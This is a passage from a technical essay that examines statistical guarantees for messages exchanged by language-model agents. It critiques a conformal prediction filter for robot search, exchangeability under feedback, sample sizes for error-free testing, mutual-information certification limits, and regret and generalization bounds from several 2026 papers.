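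When a robot sees an object, a small language model, Llama 3 8B, classifies how the object relates to the target its partner is looking for. Option A means that the object is the target, B that the target is probably nearby, and C and D that the object isn't worth mentioning. The robot mentions the object only if the model chose A or B with a probability above a cut-off. The message is a fixed sentence template filled in with open-ended object names. If nothing passes the cut-off, the robot stays silent.

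The filter seems to help. Robots that used it finished in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 for robots that explored by a fixed rule without communicating. They reached a success rate of 0.68 in half the time that the silent robots took to reach 0.65. Without the filter, communicating robots did about as well as another silent team. Robots that mentioned a similar number of objects chosen at random gained nothing either, so the improvement didn't come just from mentioning fewer objects.

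The guarantee is much less convincing than the experiment. In the usual theorem, the probability that the list contains the right answer is at least the coverage that the designer chose. Zhang and colleagues instead print the cut-off itself as the lower limit, and a cut-off of 0.7 on a model's probabilities doesn't make its lists right 70% of the time. They also place the cut-off at the 0.6 quantile of the calibration scores for A and the 0.82 quantile for B, and keep only what lies above. Under exchangeability, a correct A would then pass about 40% of the time and a correct B about 18%. (If the quantiles refer to scores on which low values are good, as the term "non-conformity threshold" suggests, these figures become 60% and 82%.)

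A strict cut-off may still be sensible because it keeps out distracting messages. But conformal prediction only bounds how often the filter drops a correct label, not how many of the labels that pass are wrong. Wrong labels matter more to the partner, who crosses the house because of them. The experiments measure success and time, but not the share of messages that were correct.

Zhang and colleagues consider 20 homes enough for 95% coverage. That coverage holds on average over all possible calibration sets, but with 20 independent calibration cases, one set in twenty gives a true coverage below 86%.

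### When messages change what agents see next

Zhang and colleagues argue that their cases are independent, partly because each robot judges only its current view. But messages influence where a robot goes, and therefore what it sees. A message about a red pillow raises the value of the pillow's area on the partner's map, so the partner is more likely to go there and judge the objects it finds.

Suppose the model misjudges 2% of objects in tidy rooms and 18% in cluttered ones. If the calibration data come equally from both, the error rate is 10%. If messages then send the robots to cluttered rooms 90% of the time, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the error rate rises to 16.4% even though neither the model nor the homes have changed.

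Calibrating with the messages switched on doesn't fully solve this, because the cut-off determines the messages, which determine the routes, which determine the data the designer uses to calculate the cut-off. The designer can avoid this circularity by fixing the whole system, including the cut-off, and then testing it in homes that weren't used to develop it.

### How many error-free trials are enough?

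A test of a finished system can be very simple. Take the limit of about 0.26% errors per message (0.256% before rounding) from the twenty-message task. If the true rate were that high, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be

(1 − 0.00256)ⁿ

This falls to 5% at n = 1,169. So if a system makes no errors in about 1,170 trials, the designer can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.26%. Allowing one error raises the requirement to about 1,850 trials, and allowing two raises it to about 2,460. The designer has to choose the number of trials and permitted errors in advance, because continuing until the results look good would invalidate the confidence level.

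A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, well below the limit, it has only a 31% chance of getting through 1,169 trials without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 89%.

Testing whole tasks is usually better than testing individual messages. If 59 independent twenty-message tasks all run without an error, the designer can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of tasks are free of errors. This takes 1,180 messages, almost the same number as testing messages individually, but only the tasks have to be independent. Messages within a task can affect one another's errors and the agents' later observations in any way, because the test includes those effects.

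The agents may write anything in such a test, as long as somebody can tell whether a message was wrong. If the grader misses one error in ten at random, the test needs about 1,300 trials instead of 1,169. The result applies only to the model, prompt, decoding settings and mix of tasks used in the test. Changing the model, prompt or settings produces a new message rule. The observer could fail on every building of a type that makes up one case in 2,000, and the system would still pass more than half the time.

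### What samples can show about information

Error counts address reliability. To prove sufficiency, an analyst needs to know how much information the messages leave out, and mutual information is hard to establish from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that no method can avoid. Take any procedure that turns N samples into a number that lies below the true mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. With a probability of at least 96%, that number is no higher than

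2 ln N + 5

in nats, for N of 50 or more. A thousand samples can therefore certify about 27 bits, and a million can certify about 47. To certify that messages convey all 64 bits of a random table with 64 entries, an analyst would need at least 350 million samples.

The proof works like the birthday problem. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 messages and no two are alike. They may come from a set of 10^100 equally likely messages, but if the set had only 50 million, the chance of a repeat would still be only about 1%. The analyst can't tell these cases apart, so a valid lower limit on the entropy can't exceed the entropy of the smaller set, which is less than 26 bits.

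The estimate that He and colleagues made for summaries has a similar ceiling. They present it as a practical tool and don't claim it is theoretically optimal. They mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to calculate the probabilities of the summaries, because smaller models sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense. McAllester and Stratos suggest subtracting one entropy estimate from another, which can give realistic values for large amounts of information but guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

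An analyst can still certify the 2 bits in the four-room case, because ordinary confidence intervals exist when the message and the target both have few possible values. By a worst-case formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013), four possible messages about four rooms require about 960,000 samples to determine the mutual information to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. The same paper improves on this by using the observed frequencies. The worst-case formula is useless for sentences, because the number of samples it requires grows at least in proportion to the number of message–target pairs.

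Sufficiency also requires the opposite kind of limit. The theorem of McAllester and Stratos concerns proofs that a message contains *at least* a certain amount of information. To prove near-sufficiency, an analyst must show that the message omits *at most* a certain amount. A receiver that forecasts well can provide this upper limit:

I(Y;U|S,M) ≤ H(Y|S,M) ≤ average log loss of any receiver

The first step holds because the omitted evidence can't remove more uncertainty than the messages leave. The second holds because no receiver can have a lower average log loss than the ideal one. So if a language model reads the messages and forecasts the casualty's room with an average log loss of 0.05 bits, the messages omit at most 0.05 bits about the room, whatever their wording. If the model never gives a room less than a 1% chance, 10,000 independent trials are enough to estimate its average loss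 to within about 0.08 bits, with 95% confidence.

This method fails when the evidence itself leaves the target uncertain. In the example of the clear or faint call, a message that reports both the door and the clarity is sufficient, but even an ideal receiver has a log loss of 1.27 bits. The inequality then shows only that the message omits at most 1.27 bits, when it actually omits none. Closing this gap requires knowing how uncertain the target is given all the evidence. Samples are rarely enough to determine this for evidence such as error logs, because each log occurs only once, and its one outcome could have been certain or due to chance.

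### A regret bound with a term for the language model

Some 2026 papers prove bounds for whole systems by making assumptions about the agents. *ADKO* (Rillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run expensive experiments and can't share their raw data, such as laboratories looking for the best conditions for a chemical reaction. After each experiment, an agent reports whether the result beat a baseline and how far from it the result was, and gives a blurred description of what it tried. A language model may add a sentence of explanation.

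Regret is the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice. For N agents over T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

C₁N√(Tζ log(1/δ)) + C₂NTbd + C₃Nσ√(T log(1/δ)) + C₄NT(1 − η)

- **ζ** measures how much there is to learn about the unknown function.
- **d** is the total variation distance between the outcomes that the language model expects and the true ones, and b converts it into regret.
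- **σ** is the size of the language model's random errors.
- **η** is the average share of the information about a result that survives in the report.

When d and η are constant, the terms that contain them grow in proportion to T. If together they allow a loss of 0.01 per agent per round, they allow 10 per agent after 1,000 rounds, and the average stays at 0.01. Rillo and colleagues argue that whenever d is above zero and η is below one, linear growth in regret is unavoidable for some problems. Keeping only the most informative reports is supposed to push η towards 1, but their limit for a memory of K reports is 1 − C/K, which is close to 1 only if K is large.

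The proof assumes that the language model's score for an experiment equals the ideal score plus a bias bounded by d, plus Gaussian noise that shrinks as informative reports accumulate. Rillo and colleagues call the noise model standard in Bayesian theories of communication, but they don't derive it from how language models behave.

Their experiments don't test it either. One uses no language model. In the other, GPT-5.4 mini proposes ten experiments per round and explains results, but a statistical formula does all the scoring, so nobody measured d or σ. The sentences seem to have been useful when four simulated laboratories worked with different solvents. In one run, a laboratory reported a reagent combination with a yield of 93.8%, a second adapted it to its own solvent and got 95.3%, and a third got 100%. When all the laboratories searched the same space, the version with the language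 model did worst. Rillo and colleagues attribute this to the bias term, but they also suggest that the laboratories' proposals may have collided.

### Choosing one convention

A team can also lose reward because its agents follow different conventions, each of which would work if everybody used it. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that a team that keeps landing on a worse convention accumulates regret in proportion to the number of learning rounds. They address this by rewarding each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. An agent then picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected value and α is a temperature.

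The proof requires the lowest temperature to exceed a coupling constant, which measures how strongly the agents' choices depend on one another. The team then has exactly one equilibrium. With some further smoothness conditions, learning approaches this equilibrium quickly, and total regret stays bounded however long learning continues.

This regret is measured against the new equilibrium, which may be poor. Suppose two agents must each number the rooms from the west or from the east, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. At α = 0.2, there are two good equilibria, one for each convention, and in each both agents use that convention about 99% of the time. At α = 0.5 or above, in the only remaining equilibrium, both agents toss a coin and match half the time. Specifying the numbering in both prompts would work better.

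In *DICE*, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can be conservative for language models and treat it mainly as a design principle. They calculate the coupling constant for a small two-by-two game but track only indirect signs of stability for language models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, their methods beat comparable ones by an average of 4.3 points with frozen models and 8.5 with fine-tuning. These gains support the design but don't establish that the condition held. With frozen models, the agents also choose settings such as the decoding temperature, so even a unique equilibrium wouldn't show that their messages contain what a receiver needs.

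### From training data to new situations

Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking*, bound the difference between a team's average loss on its training data and its expected loss in new situations. For one choice of a free parameter, their proof limits this gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

2s · exp(D/2) / √(nδ)

Here n is the number of training examples, s limits how widely the loss varies, and D measures how far training has moved the agents' parameters from a distribution fixed in advance. (The printed theorem has D/4 instead of D/2, which doesn't match the proof.) With 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.045 if D is 0. If D is 10, the limit is above 6, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

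The proof assumes that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Any loss with fixed limits satisfies this assumption. Log loss may not, because it has no upper limit, and the training objective of Xiao and colleagues includes a term of that kind. They tested their method on a 5G prototype in which one agent watches phone traffic and signals to another, which allocates network resources. The gap between training and later accuracy was smaller than with an older method, but they did not check the assumption or the value of the bound. The messages were learned signals, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about language models.

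A small gap also doesn't mean the messages are good. The observer that always writes "room 1" has a gap of zero, because it is wrong as often after training as during it.
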